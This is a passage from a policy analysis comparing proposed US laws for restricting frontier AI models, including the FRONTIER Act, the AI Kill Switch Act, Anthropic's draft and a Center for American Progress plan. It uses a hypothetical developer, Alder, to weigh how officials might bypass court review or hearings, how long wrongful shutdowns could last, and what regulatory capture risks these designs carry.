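A careful procedure protects Alder only if the official has to use it. Otherwise, an official who found the FRONTIER Act's hearing a nuisance could send an export-control letter instead, as the Commerce Department did in June. The bill therefore makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground is unenforceable, and the developer can challenge it in court immediately.

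The clause applies only to orders that rest at least in substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk, so the official could avoid it by giving another reason. He could write that Alder's model might help a foreign army gather intelligence, or that he does not trust Alder as a supplier. The Pentagon gave the second kind of reason for its label on Anthropic, so this clause would probably not have prevented that label. Alder would have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext, and the evidence would be in the government's files.

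It is less clear how far Anthropic's draft would block other routes. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that the court procedure doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the official in the scenario could avoid a sceptical judge by using the same law that took Fable 5 offline. It is surprising that Anthropic, given its history, left this possibility open.

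The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply whatever legal authority he uses, so that an official could not escape these checks by citing a different statute. One abuse it considers is a president holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family has invested release its own. Disclosure would help to expose this, because the public could compare the two decisions.

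The proposal leaves the trigger and the deadlines to Congress, so it is hard to say how long Alder would wait for a judge. The override would probably come too late to help, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can normally overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president could veto. Congress could avoid this problem by making restrictions lapse after a month unless it votes to extend them, but a justified restriction might then lapse because the two houses could not agree.

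### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | First check on a bad order | When a justified order takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export law, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Officials' view of national security | A lawsuit on narrow grounds | The same day |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing in his own department within 30 days of a request; a judge after up to 37 days | The same day |
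| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | The trigger itself, then the D.C. Circuit with no deadline | The same day, but only after an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk | The judge, before the model goes offline | When the judge rules |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | Broadly human-level ability, among others | None named in the sponsors' summary | For the pause, when the law takes effect |
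| Center for American Progress | The president | Left to Congress | Disclosure and a court | Left to Congress |
| Private regulators | A licensed private body | Failing the body's standard | The official cannot order a withdrawal himself | When the body has tested the model, if the developer complies |

### No approval power, or one set by statute?

Some critics would rather not give officials this power at all. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, another Cato Institute post, predicts that any agency deciding which models are safe will succumb to regulatory capture and politics. He argues that the US Food and Drug Administration has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and that the temptation would be greater with AI because models produce speech. A statute cannot remove this danger. In the scenario, every proposal that gives the official real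 power also lets him do Alder some harm.

But Londoño also thinks the improvised system of 2026 is worse in some respects than formal licensing. A drug regulator has to justify its decisions publicly on technical grounds, and companies can appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Londoño therefore wants Congress to set clear limits that apply only to significant risks.

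The events of June support him on this point, because officials withdrew two AI models in an afternoon even though they had no statute specifically for doing so. They would keep their existing powers if Congress passed no new law, so anyone who wants the government to have no such power would also have to persuade Congress to restrict export controls. That restriction would be hard to defend if a model really could help someone attack a hospital.

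A statute could still make matters worse if officials used it to shut down models more often than they would without one. Suppose that without a statute they wrongly shut down one model every two years for 18 days, an average of nine days a year. Now suppose a statute makes orders so routine that they wrongly shut down one model every year. If a judge ends each shutdown after seven days, the total falls to seven days a year, but if each one lasts the 37 days that can pass under the FRONTIER Act before a judge sees the case, it rises to 37. Legislators who fear a politicised approval power could therefore greatly reduce the time models are wrongly shut down by requiring the first court hearing a month earlier.
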